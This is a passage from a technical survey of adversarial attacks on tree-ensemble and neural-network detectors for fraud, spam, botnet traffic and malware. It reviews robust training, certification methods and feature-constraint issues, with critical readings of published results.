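Because only thresholds matter, an attacker has a finite number of choices. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the search for the smallest successful change as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1:

- Each comparison with a threshold gets a variable, which is 1 if the feature is below the threshold. A link share below 40% is also below 55%, so the program rules out contradictory answers.
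- Each leaf gets a variable. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it has to agree with the comparisons on the path to it.
- The scores of the active leaves must add up to the wrong prediction.
- Among all the solutions, the solver looks for the one closest to the original record.

If the solver finishes, the change it has found is the smallest that can fool the model. This measures robustness exactly, whereas attacks such as CAA give only an upper limit. However, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A single record can take up to an hour, which is far too slow for adversarial training.

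Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% or less, but they were the easiest to fool. To make the boosted trees harder to fool, the researchers used a faster, approximate attack. Before adding each tree, they used it to alter up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, then trained the new tree on both the original and altered images.

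After 1,000 rounds of this adversarial boosting, the model was the hardest to fool by changing a few pixels. But it had become easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees when the attack limited the size of the changes instead of their number.

Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that such disappointing results occur because boosting never revises a finished tree, so the weak trees from the early rounds stay in the model. The card-fraud training loop also keeps its early trees and may have the same problem.

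### Choosing each split for the worst case

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that best separates the classes. Hongge Chen and colleagues instead judge each split by the worst result an attacker could cause:

$$j^*,\eta^* = \arg\max_{j,\,\eta}\ \min_{x_i'\in B(x_i)} S\big(j,\eta,\{x_i'\}\big)$$

Here $j$ is the feature, $\eta$ the threshold, $S$ the quality of the split, and $B(x_i)$ the set of records that an attacker can reach from record $x_i$ within the budget. The training attack therefore happens within every split, starting with the first tree.

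Suppose a detector looks only at the share of an account's posts that contain a link. Three legitimate accounts have shares of 5%, 28% and 52%, and three spam accounts have 58%, 72% and 90%. Within the budget, any account can lower its share by up to 15 percentage points or raise it by up to 5. The detector flags accounts whose share is at or above a threshold, and the algorithm tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring shares as the threshold.

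| Threshold | Correct, no attack | Correct, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 40% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 55% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 65% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 81% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The usual threshold is 55%, which separates the accounts perfectly. Under attack, however, the spammer at 58% can drop to 43% and escape detection, and the legitimate account at 52% can rise to 57% and get flagged. A threshold of 40% always flags the legitimate account at 52% by mistake, but no attack can cause a second error, because the spammer at 58% can't drop below 43% and the account at 28% can't rise above 33%.

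Tree-growing programs usually measure how mixed the two groups are instead of counting errors. One such measure is Gini impurity, $1-p^2-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of spam in a group. For a split at 55%, the average impurity over both groups is 0 without an attack and 0.44 in the worst case. For a split at 40%, it is 0.25 in both cases, so the robust method still selects 40%.

Finding the worst case for every possible split is difficult because any record close enough to the threshold to cross it could end up on either side. With 20 such records, there are more than a million possible arrangements. For boosted trees, Hongge Chen and colleagues check only four: leave the records where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. In the example, swapping the accounts at 52% and 58% is the worst case.

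Fooling the robust boosted trees took changes 1.15 to 2.3 times as large as fooling ordinary ones on eight non-image datasets, and 2.4 to 5.2 times as large on three image datasets. The black-box attack used to measure these changes is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools a model. Robust training sometimes reduced accuracy substantially, as on a genetics dataset, where it fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

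In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the four cases with a greedy search that takes the uncertain records one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. In about 93% of the splits they checked, the search found a worse case than the earlier shortcut did. On four datasets, the exact attack then needed changes averaging 1.25 times as large for boosted trees and 1.7 times as large for random forests.

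One of the random forests appears robust partly because it rarely predicts the smaller class. It showed the largest gain over the earlier method, but its accuracy was 92.3% on data where always predicting the larger class would score 90.5%.

### A separate cost for each feature and direction

The budget in the example allowed larger decreases than increases. If accounts could move 15 points in either direction, no threshold would classify more than four of them correctly in the worst case. Training against changes that attackers are unlikely to make can therefore rule out a good split.

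Yizheng Chen and colleagues sort each feature's possible changes into four cost levels (negligible, low, medium and high), separately for increases and decreases. Each level has its own budget, and together these define a box around every record:

$$C(x^j) = [\,x^j - l_j,\; x^j + h_j\,]$$

Here $l_j$ and $h_j$ are the largest allowed decrease and increase of feature $j$, as fractions of its range.

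The researchers evaluated the method on 186,526 tweets with spam links and 236,146 harmless ones, training on 70% and testing on the rest. The 25 features describe the account and the chain of redirects from the tweeted link to the final page. Spammers can easily use fewer hashtags, but posting many more tweets draws attention, so they assigned that change a medium cost.

They assigned a high cost to only three changes. Spreading the final pages over more servers, so that each hosts fewer domains, requires a spammer to rent more of the expensive hosting that tolerates abuse. Using more server addresses for each final page is also expensive. Shortening the geographical distance a chain covers is hard because spammers rely on whatever servers they can get around the world.

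The test used the exact attack with the total cost of all changes as its new objective. In the main version, moving a feature across its full range costs 1, 2 or 4 at the negligible, low and medium levels respectively, and high-cost changes are impossible. The table shows the average cost of fooling several of the boosted models. The cost-aware budgets run from negligible to high.

| Training budget | Accuracy | False alarms | Spam caught at 1% false alarms | Cost to evade |
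|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 0.010 |
| Uniform, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% | 0.080 |
| Uniform, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 79.1% | 0.133 |
| Uniform, 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% | 0.156 |
| 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% | 0.099 |
| 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% | 0.106 |
| 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 69.1% | 0.034 |
| 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 0.104 |

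In the headline result, cost-aware training raised the evasion cost from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. The model with the smallest cost-aware budget in the table looks like a better choice, since its evasion cost is almost as high and it catches 96.1% of spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 79.5% for the headline model. It also beats the uniform model with a budget of 0.03 on every measure in the table.

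The two larger uniform budgets raised the cost of evasion further but caused many more false alarms. The advantage of cost-aware training is therefore a better balance between robustness and accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from choosing among more models, because Yizheng Chen and colleagues tried 19 cost-aware budgets and only three uniform ones.

The 10.6-fold increase also comes from comparing models of different sizes. The ordinary model had 30 trees with up to 8 levels of splits, and the robust models had 150 trees with up to 24. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) found in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that deeper forests tended to be easier to fool on large datasets, so the extra depth probably did not produce the gain.

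The headline model can be evaded within its training budget. An attack with a total cost of 0.106 could move a single negligible-cost feature by 10.6% of its range, and the model was trained against moves of up to 12%. Any other combination of changes with the same total cost also fits inside the training box. Greedy training raises the cost of evasion but does not guarantee robustness, and the model trained with the largest cost-aware budget in the table had a much lower evasion cost. With a box that large, so many records can cross each threshold that the training may have trouble distinguishing good splits from bad ones.

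### Faster training and guarantees

Later methods made robust splitting faster. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, which quickly computes the worst-case Gini impurity of a split. It also has a setting for the share of cases that an attacker will alter, since most users of a system are not attackers. TREANT lets users write rules for what an attacker can change. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes it as more flexible but slower.

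Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training trees on samples of up to 10,000 records. On IEEE-CIS card payments, exact checks gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 seconds |
| Hongge Chen's boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 seconds |
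| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Robust boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 47 minutes |

TREANT could not finish within 48 hours on this dataset. The gains look large, but the attack could change each feature by only 0.015% of its range, which would be less than \$5 if payments ran up to \$30,000. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class, which accuracy alone does not rule out.

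*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) still uses a simpler approach. It adds records altered by Square Attack, equal in number to a quarter of the original training set, and retrains the trees. On phishing data, this raised XGBoost's robustness score against Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755. The training and the test used the same attack, so a stronger one might expose remaining weaknesses.

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within the budget can alter a prediction. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found a fast way to compute certificates for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump uses one feature, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each feature separately, so the worst case for the whole model is the sum of the worst cases for the individual features:

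$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,F(x+\delta) = \sum_{k}\ \min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon} y\,F_k(x_k+\delta_k)$$

The label $y$ is 1 or −1, $F$ is the model's total score, and $F_k$ is the part of it that depends on feature $k$. If the result is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed.

For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst case of each tree. These worst cases may require contradictory changes, such as a higher link share in one tree and a lower one in another. A positive result still proves that the record is safe, but the method fails to certify some safe records.

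*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) removes such contradictions by restricting the trees. If two trees use the same feature, their thresholds for it must be more than twice the budget apart, so that changing the feature can affect at most one of them. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) extended this to boosted trees in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the time for an exact check then grows only linearly with the size of the model.

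On a dataset of web spam, checking 500 records took 4 seconds for the restricted model, compared with 2,142 seconds for an ordinary model of the same size using an existing tool. Both models were 99% accurate. The restricted model was provably correct under attack on 96% of records, while the existing tool could only show that the figure for the ordinary model was between 61% and 97%.

The budget in this test was 0.0008 of each feature's range, but the restriction becomes severe at larger budgets. With a budget of 0.05, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees could use any one feature.

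These certificates apply to one record at a time. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) defines six properties that must hold for every possible input and trains classifiers to satisfy them.

### What happens when features depend on each other

A single split tests one feature, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker could change other features at the same time. It matters when a model combines splits on several features, because the box allows any combination of values within each feature's limits. In the Twitter data, for example, the number of domains in a redirect chain could fall while the number of domain endings, such as .com, rises. The chain could then have more endings than domains, which is impossible.

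If the box contains every record that an attacker can produce, a certificate is valid even if the box also contains impossible records, because a model that is safe against everything in the box is safe against the real attacks. But guarding against impossible records can reduce the model's accuracy.

Suppose a detector flags accounts that make at least 40 posts a day or include at least 0.5 links per post. A spammer who must send 20 links a day spreads them over 30 posts, or 0.67 links per post. Adding posts without links lowers this ratio, but it falls below 0.5 only above 40 posts a day, which gets the account flagged for posting too often, so the spammer can evade the detector only by sending fewer links.

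A robust training method that lets the ratio fall by 0.2 on its own would consider an account with 30 posts and a ratio of 0.47. The detector would miss this account, although an account with 30 posts and 20 links cannot have that ratio. To guard against it, the training could lower the threshold for the ratio to 0.46. This is harmless if no legitimate accounts have ratios between 0.46 and 0.5, but if many do, the detector now flags them for no benefit.

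The separate limits can also be too tight. If the spammer sends 10 links instead of 20 in the same 30 posts, the ratio falls by 0.33, which is outside the box, so a certificate for the box would not apply to this attack. The limit for a computed feature has to cover every change in its inputs, but widening it allows more impossible records.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by removing some highly correlated features. For instance, they kept only the average where the original data had both a maximum and an average. They did not measure how much of the remaining loss in accuracy came from impossible records. Their box is also conservative because it lets all 25 features move to their limits at once, while in the test the total change across features counts against the attacker.

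Dependence is easier to include in the exact attack. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to add the rule that exactly one column in a one-hot group of $K$ columns is active:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i = K-1$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if column $i$ is below 0.5, which must be true for all but one of the columns. An integer program could also include a linear rule, such as the limit on domain endings, but a nonlinear formula like the one for loan instalments would need an approximation. Attacking a trained model with and without such rules would show how much of its apparent weakness comes from records that cannot exist.

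## Botnets and malware: training on impossible records

Attacks that produce feasible records are slower to run and much harder to build than attacks that ignore the rules. A defender could save that time and work if training on impossible records also protected a model against feasible ones. Researchers have tested this on malicious programs and botnets, groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely.

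### FENCE: changing a family of features together

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a neural network that detects botnet traffic. They used the three recordings of the Neris botnet in CTU-13, a public set of 13 recordings of normal and botnet traffic from a Czech university network.

A monitoring program logs each connection's duration, packet count, byte count and port, a number that indicates the type of service (443 is encrypted web traffic). The researchers computed the total, minimum and maximum of the bytes, packets and durations for each of 17 common ports in each one-minute window. The resulting table has 756 features, the same number as TabularBench's botnet dataset.

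The simulated attacker controls an infected computer and can add connections but not remove any, because the botnet still has to do its work. FENCE alters a record as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and pick the most influential feature that the attacker can change.
2. Find the family of features that depend on one another, here all the features of the same port.
3. Add a fixed number of connections on that port, and use the gradient to set how many packets each one sends.
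4. Update the rest of the family. Bytes and durations have to stay within the range that this number of packets allows, and the totals, minima and maxima have to match.
5. If the record has moved further than the budget allows, halve the change and update the family again.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the model classifies the record as benign or the attack runs out of steps.

CAPGD changes all the columns and then repairs the record. FENCE changes one family at a time and keeps it consistent throughout.

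In one of the published examples, the attack adds 12 connections on port 443, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, or 112,404 bytes per connection. Suppose the infected computer had already made four connections on this port, sending 600, 2,000, 5,000 and 12,400 bytes. The features then change together:

| Port 443 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 4 | 16 |
| Total bytes | 20,000 | 1,368,848 |
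| Smallest connection | 600 | 600 |
| Largest connection | 12,400 | 112,404 |
| Average connection | 5,000 | 85,553 |

The CTU-13 features don't include the average, but FENCE can also update averages by dividing the new total by the new count. An attack that changed each column independently could raise the largest connection to 112,404 bytes while leaving the total at 20,000, which is impossible because the total includes the largest connection.

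Each added connection lasts about seven minutes, longer than the one-minute window. The example therefore seems to assume that the detector counts all of a connection's traffic in a single window.

The detector caught 397 of 407 malicious records in the recording left out of training. FENCE could disguise 99% of them within an $\ell_2$ distance of 16. The detector's AUC fell from 0.98 without an attack to 0.93 at distance 8, 0.77 at distance 10 and 0.12 at distance 12.

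Chernikova and Oprea also tested FENCE on a company's private data about malicious web domains and compared it with an image attack by Carlini and Wagner. At distance 20, the image attack fooled the model on 98% of the domains, but its records were impossible. In one, a single computer made 233.56 connections to a domain, but the average per computer was recorded as 59.94. When the researchers corrected the dependent features after the attack, only 2 of 412 records still fooled the model, while FENCE succeeded on 98.3%.

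Even FENCE's records can be impractical. One raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616, which would mean waiting almost nine years if the unit is days. Chernikova and Oprea suggest making the feature immutable if that wait is too long.

Adversarial training with FENCE on the domain data reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 16.5% at the same distance, and the AUC without an attack stayed at about 0.89. The test used the same attack as the training, so a different attack might succeed more often. Training the network, which has only two hidden layers, took 11 passes through the data at about seven hours each.

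### An image attack on network traffic

A study by Silva and colleagues shows that an image attack can be a misleading test. They trained boosted trees to detect network intrusions from four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The state is a category, such as "reset", stored in one-hot columns that can hold only 0 or 1. HopSkipJump, the black-box attack also used in FraudBench, put values as high as 247,739 in these columns.

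The researchers also ran a constrained version. After the attack finishes, this version rounds the byte count to a whole number and repairs the one-hot groups as FraudBench does.

| HopSkipJump | Predictions changed | Adjusted for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Constrained | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The adjustment gives less weight to records that are far from the originals. The unconstrained records had a typical distance of 147, compared with a plausibility limit of about 4, so they received a weight of about 0.0014. The constrained records stayed within the limit and kept their full weight.

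Silva and colleagues combine several such measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 ("robust") against the unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") against the constrained ones. However, the constrained group also included A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, which changed 89.2% of predictions. By the study's formula, constrained HopSkipJump alone would give a score of about 55, so most of the drop from 73 to 13 comes from adding a better attack, and a smaller part from the constraints.

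The constraints cover only data types and one-hot groups, so they would accept a record that combines the UDP protocol with a "reset" state, even though only TCP connections can be reset. Silva and colleagues did not train a model against either version, so their results concern testing rather than defence.

### Cheap training in three domains

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models against unrealistic attacks that take little compute, then tested the models against realistic attacks. They chose three domains for which realistic attacks already existed.

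| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Seconds per example | Realistic attack | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | TextFooler | 0.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | FENCE | 0.95 |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.002 | AIMED | 45.3 |

DeepWordBug replaces letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, turning the same phrase into "faintly executed comedy". AIMED alters actual program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work.

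The botnet data again came from CTU-13, with two more botnets, Rbot and Virut. The malware dataset has the same 24,222 features as the one in TabularBench, but the model is a random forest. The table shows the share of attacked examples that each model classified correctly under the realistic attack.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
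| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Adversarial training with low-compute attacks gave full protection on botnets, some on text and almost none on malware. None of the botnet records PGD generated satisfied the constraints, but training on them worked as well as training on FENCE's and reduced performance on ordinary traffic less. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 after PGD training and to 0.719 after FENCE training.

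Generating four times as many low-compute examples did not help on text or malware. Training on records that satisfied the listed constraints did not help on malware either. After Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the forest on such records, generated by MOEVA, it detected 75.8% of AIMED's programs, slightly fewer than before.

The botnet scores should be read with caution because they cover only malicious traffic. If the 100% on Rbot refers to every botnet record, the detector must raise many false alarms, because its AUC after PGD training is only 0.635. When every botnet record scores above the alarm threshold, the AUC is at least the share of legitimate records below the threshold, so at least 36.5% of legitimate traffic would trigger an alarm. If the researchers attacked only traffic that the detector had already caught, as their threat model suggests, the 100% leaves out any botnet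 traffic it had missed. The paper's text also reports smaller gains (96% for PGD and 95.3% for FENCE) than its table.

### Testing the explanation

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that cheap examples help when they resemble realistic ones. They compare the direction in which the two attacks move an example, how far they move it, and which features they change. For direction they use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call the distance measure aggressiveness:

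$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the straight-line distance, $x$ is the original example, and $\hat x$ is the altered one. The point $x^{nn}$ is the nearest correctly classified real example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
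| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

These two measures set malware apart, but they do not explain why training on impossible examples helped more on botnets than on text. Film reviews and the Neris botnet data have almost the same cosine similarity, and the distances match better for the reviews. Yet this training achieved all of the possible gain on Neris and only about a third of it on the reviews.

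To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's, and that PGD and FENCE both change the bytes sent from port 443 more than any other botnet feature. The explanation is plausible, but with so many properties and only three domains, it is easy to find a property that fits the results.

The malware average of 42.26 may also depend on a few extreme programs. The paper's table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MOEVA, whose average is 0.02. The two standard deviations are probably swapped.

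The min-max objective protects a model only against changes inside the set used for training, which suggests a simpler explanation. On botnets, PGD and FENCE had the same distance budget of 12, so PGD could search the whole region that contained FENCE's records. On malware, PGD's examples stayed much closer to the originals than AIMED's did, so AIMED's programs were outside the region covered by training. On text, changing letters produces different sentences from changing words.

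This fits all three results, but it is not proven either, because the experiments differ in other ways. The botnet detectors were neural networks that faced new attacks throughout training. The malware detector was a random forest that the researchers retrained only once. Its PGD examples came from an attack on a separate neural network. A clearer test would use the same model and training method in every experiment and vary only the region that the low-compute attack can reach.

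The benefit of realistic training on malware may also be narrower than it looks. AIMED changed 266 features in every program it altered, and the retraining data included altered malware but no altered harmless programs. The forest could therefore have learned to recognise AIMED's traces, a form of label leakage. This would help against criminals who use AIMED, but a different tool may leave other traces.

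### Why a change to a program has side effects

The botnet features follow from formulas, so FENCE can recalculate them. A malware detector's features come from a program file, and include the libraries the program uses and the functions it calls. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that working backwards from features to a program is difficult because different programs can have the same features, and some combinations of features do not belong to any working program.

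Suppose an attack switches on a feature that records a call to a certain function. A program that really makes this call also needs valid inputs for the function and the library that contains it, and these may switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Here $z$ is the original program, $T$ the change to it, and $\varphi$ the software that extracts the features. The original features are $x$, the change the attacker intended is $\delta$, and the side effects are $\eta$.

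Side effects resemble the repair step in CAPGD, but no formula can predict them, and the same addition can affect two programs differently. Because side effects do not follow the gradient, they may help the attack or undo it.

Switching a feature off can be even harder, because the program may need the code that produces it. A gradient attack could therefore produce harmless-looking features that only a broken program would have. Pierazzi and colleagues also require an altered program to keep its original behaviour, look plausible to a human analyst, and survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Rules about columns cannot express all of these requirements, which may be why MOEVA's feasible records were no better for training than PGD's.

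*Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given malicious program may have no working variant that fools a given detector. In that case, even a perfect attack cannot provide a realistic example for training.

Training on impossible records can still be useful in principle. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real program can succeed only if an attack on the features succeeds under the same feature constraints. A detector that resisted every allowed change to its features would therefore also resist every attack with a real program. That much robustness is hard to achieve, especially with thousands of features.

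### Realistic training can also be too narrow

Later experiments on Android malware show that realistic examples are not always better for training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) compared two realistic attacks with two unrealistic ones. Of the realistic attacks, PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the model, while EvadeDroid uses no inside knowledge. The unrealistic attacks, PGD and JSMA, were both developed for images and change features regardless of whether a working app could have them.

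The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy a neural network gained from each kind of training. DREBIN and RAMDA are two ways of describing an app, and RAMDA uses far fewer features. Each attack could change at most 50 features.

| Features | Training attack | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| DREBIN | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
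| DREBIN | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| RAMDA | PGD | 47.4 | 59.4 |
| RAMDA | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy's realistic examples protected the network against PK-Greedy but hardly against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealistic examples gave much broader protection. With RAMDA features, EvadeDroid's realistic examples gave the best protection against both attacks.

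Bostani and colleagues found that training transfers better when it changes the same features as the later attack, which supports part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation. An equal budget is not enough, because the training attack also has to find the weak spots within that budget. PGD had the same limit as the realistic attacks but gave less protection than JSMA in all four comparisons.

Unrealistic training can make a detector worse on ordinary apps, depending on the model. With DREBIN features, PGD training lowered a linear classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.1% to 72.6%, while PK-Greedy training lowered it only to 85.1%. The neural network's score did not fall after training with either attack. According to Bostani and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, found a similar trade-off in detectors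 that read a program's bytes directly. Unrealistic training made those detectors reasonably robust but much worse on unaltered programs.

Training on realistic examples is also slow. Even after Bostani and colleagues cut the time per example from over 200 seconds to about one second, a single pass through the data with PK-Greedy could take 15 hours.

The strength of the attack's search matters even when every training example is a working program. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks that choose from the same set of changes to Android malware. One, also called REPLICANT, learns its strategy by reinforcement learning. Training the detector against REPLICANT kept the success rates of both attacks below 17%, while training it against the other, older attack left it more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT.

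Both defences started from the changes the defender knew about. When McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker more ways to alter a program, adversarial training gave less protection.

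## Correlation and cost: replacing the uniform perturbation budget

In the malware experiments, training examples that took little compute to generate gave better protection when they changed the same features as the later attack. Ordinary PGD doesn't specifically target those features, because its budget weights all features equally. A defender can steer it toward them by changing what counts as a small perturbation, without changing the rest of the training loop.

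### Budgets shaped by importance and correlation

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$ with

$$\lVert \Omega\,\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix that the defender chooses. If $\Omega$ is diagonal, it holds one weight per feature, and feature $i$ can move by at most $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. Erdemir and colleagues give important features small weights, so that the attack can move them further. They measure importance by a feature's correlation with the label, or by Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features. They also test a mutability mask like the one in FraudBench.

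Separate weights ignore how features relate to one another. The Mahalanobis distance includes this:

$$d_M(\delta)=\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose income and savings both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For a change of $a$ in income and $b$ in savings, the squared distance is

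$$\frac{a^2+b^2-1.8\,ab}{0.19}$$

| Income | Savings | Ordinary squared length | Mahalanobis squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 5.26 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 20 |

A budget just large enough for an attack to raise both features by 1 would let it raise income alone by only 0.45, or move the two features in opposite directions by 0.23 each.

For Gaussian data, Erdemir and colleagues link a smaller Mahalanobis distance to a more probable change. However, a probable change can still produce an improbable record, and vice versa. An applicant with income one standard deviation above average and savings one below is very unusual. Moving both to the average would make the applicant typical, but this change has a squared Mahalanobis length of 20.

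### Why the other features stay where they are

The new budget might seem to propagate changes, since it favours moving correlated features together. But Erdemir and colleagues keep PGD's ordinary gradient step and alter only the projection, which shrinks an oversized change by a single factor:

$$\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\Omega\,\delta\rVert_p}$$

Shrinking a change does not alter its direction. If a linear model uses only income, the gradient points along income, and an attack that follows it never changes savings. With a Mahalanobis budget of 1, this attack can raise income by 0.44. A better attack raises income by 1 within the same budget by also raising savings by 0.9, which makes the rise in income less unusual.

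For a linear model, the best direction is $\Sigma\nabla L$, the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix. A step in that direction would change savings along with income. The published method leaves this out, so in the example it explores less than half of the increase in income that its budget permits. This shortfall may be smaller in a neural network, whose gradient usually involves many features at once.

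### Results on malware, credit and spam

Erdemir and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with each budget, and set the budgets so that the average change had about the same Euclidean length. The table shows the share of disguised malicious files, bad loans and spam accounts that each model caught at its best training budget. The Mahalanobis row uses the covariance of the class the attacker wants to imitate.

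| Training | Windows malware | PDF malware | Credit | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0% | 11.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Uniform budget | 90.2% | 87.4% | 70.6% | 89.6% |
| Weighted by correlation with label | 90.5% | – | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| Mahalanobis budget | 90.9% | 92.9% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| Mask | 95.8% | – | – | – |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training itself, and the shape of the budget adds a few points at most. On Windows malware, masking the training attack helped far more than using correlations did. The test attacks pad a working program with extra bytes, such as text from a Microsoft licence agreement, which affects only three groups among the 2,381 features. The mask limited the training attack to those same groups. This is a best case, because a real defender would not know the attack so exactly.

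The Windows test used 9,000 altered programs prepared in advance. Some were designed to fool an ordinary network, others a network with uniform adversarial training or a set of boosted trees. An attacker who adapted to the finished model might do better. Adversarial training also made one attack slightly more effective. Padding with zeros got 35 in 1,000 programs past the ordinary network and 51 in 1,000 past the network trained with the largest uniform budget.

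The credit result is weak evidence. The test contained 155 altered applications, so a lead of 0.7 points is about one application. The ordinary network was right 69.7% of the time, roughly what a lender would achieve by approving everyone, since 300 of the 1,000 applicants in the German Credit dataset are bad risks.

On spam, the advantage of non-uniform training depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.3, the Mahalanobis model caught 67.9% of disguised spam accounts, compared with 58.3% for the uniform model. At 0.7, the uniform model did slightly better, with 89.6% against 89.1%, although Erdemir and colleagues write that non-uniform training did better at every budget.

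The Mahalanobis model also resisted attacks designed for images better, which is surprising because a uniform budget should suit them. At a training budget of 1, it caught 81.3% of spam accounts under FGSM, while the uniform model caught 40.2%. Part of the reason may be that the budgets matched only on average, so some training records could move much further than others. Erdemir and colleagues tested a version that also capped the ordinary length of every change. In one comparison under PGD, the uniform model caught 30.5%, the capped Mahalanobis model 47.9% and the uncapped one 61.8%, so the cap removed nearly half of the advantage over the uniform model.

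### Certificates for a different region

Certificates like those for decision trees also exist for neural networks, and Erdemir and colleagues adapted two methods for computing them. One replaces each unit of the network with looser linear bounds and calculates a guaranteed worst case. They applied this method to 1,000 spam accounts with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Training | Certified, uniform region | Certified, Mahalanobis region |
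|---|---|---|
| Uniform budget | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis budget | 43.0% | 81.3% |

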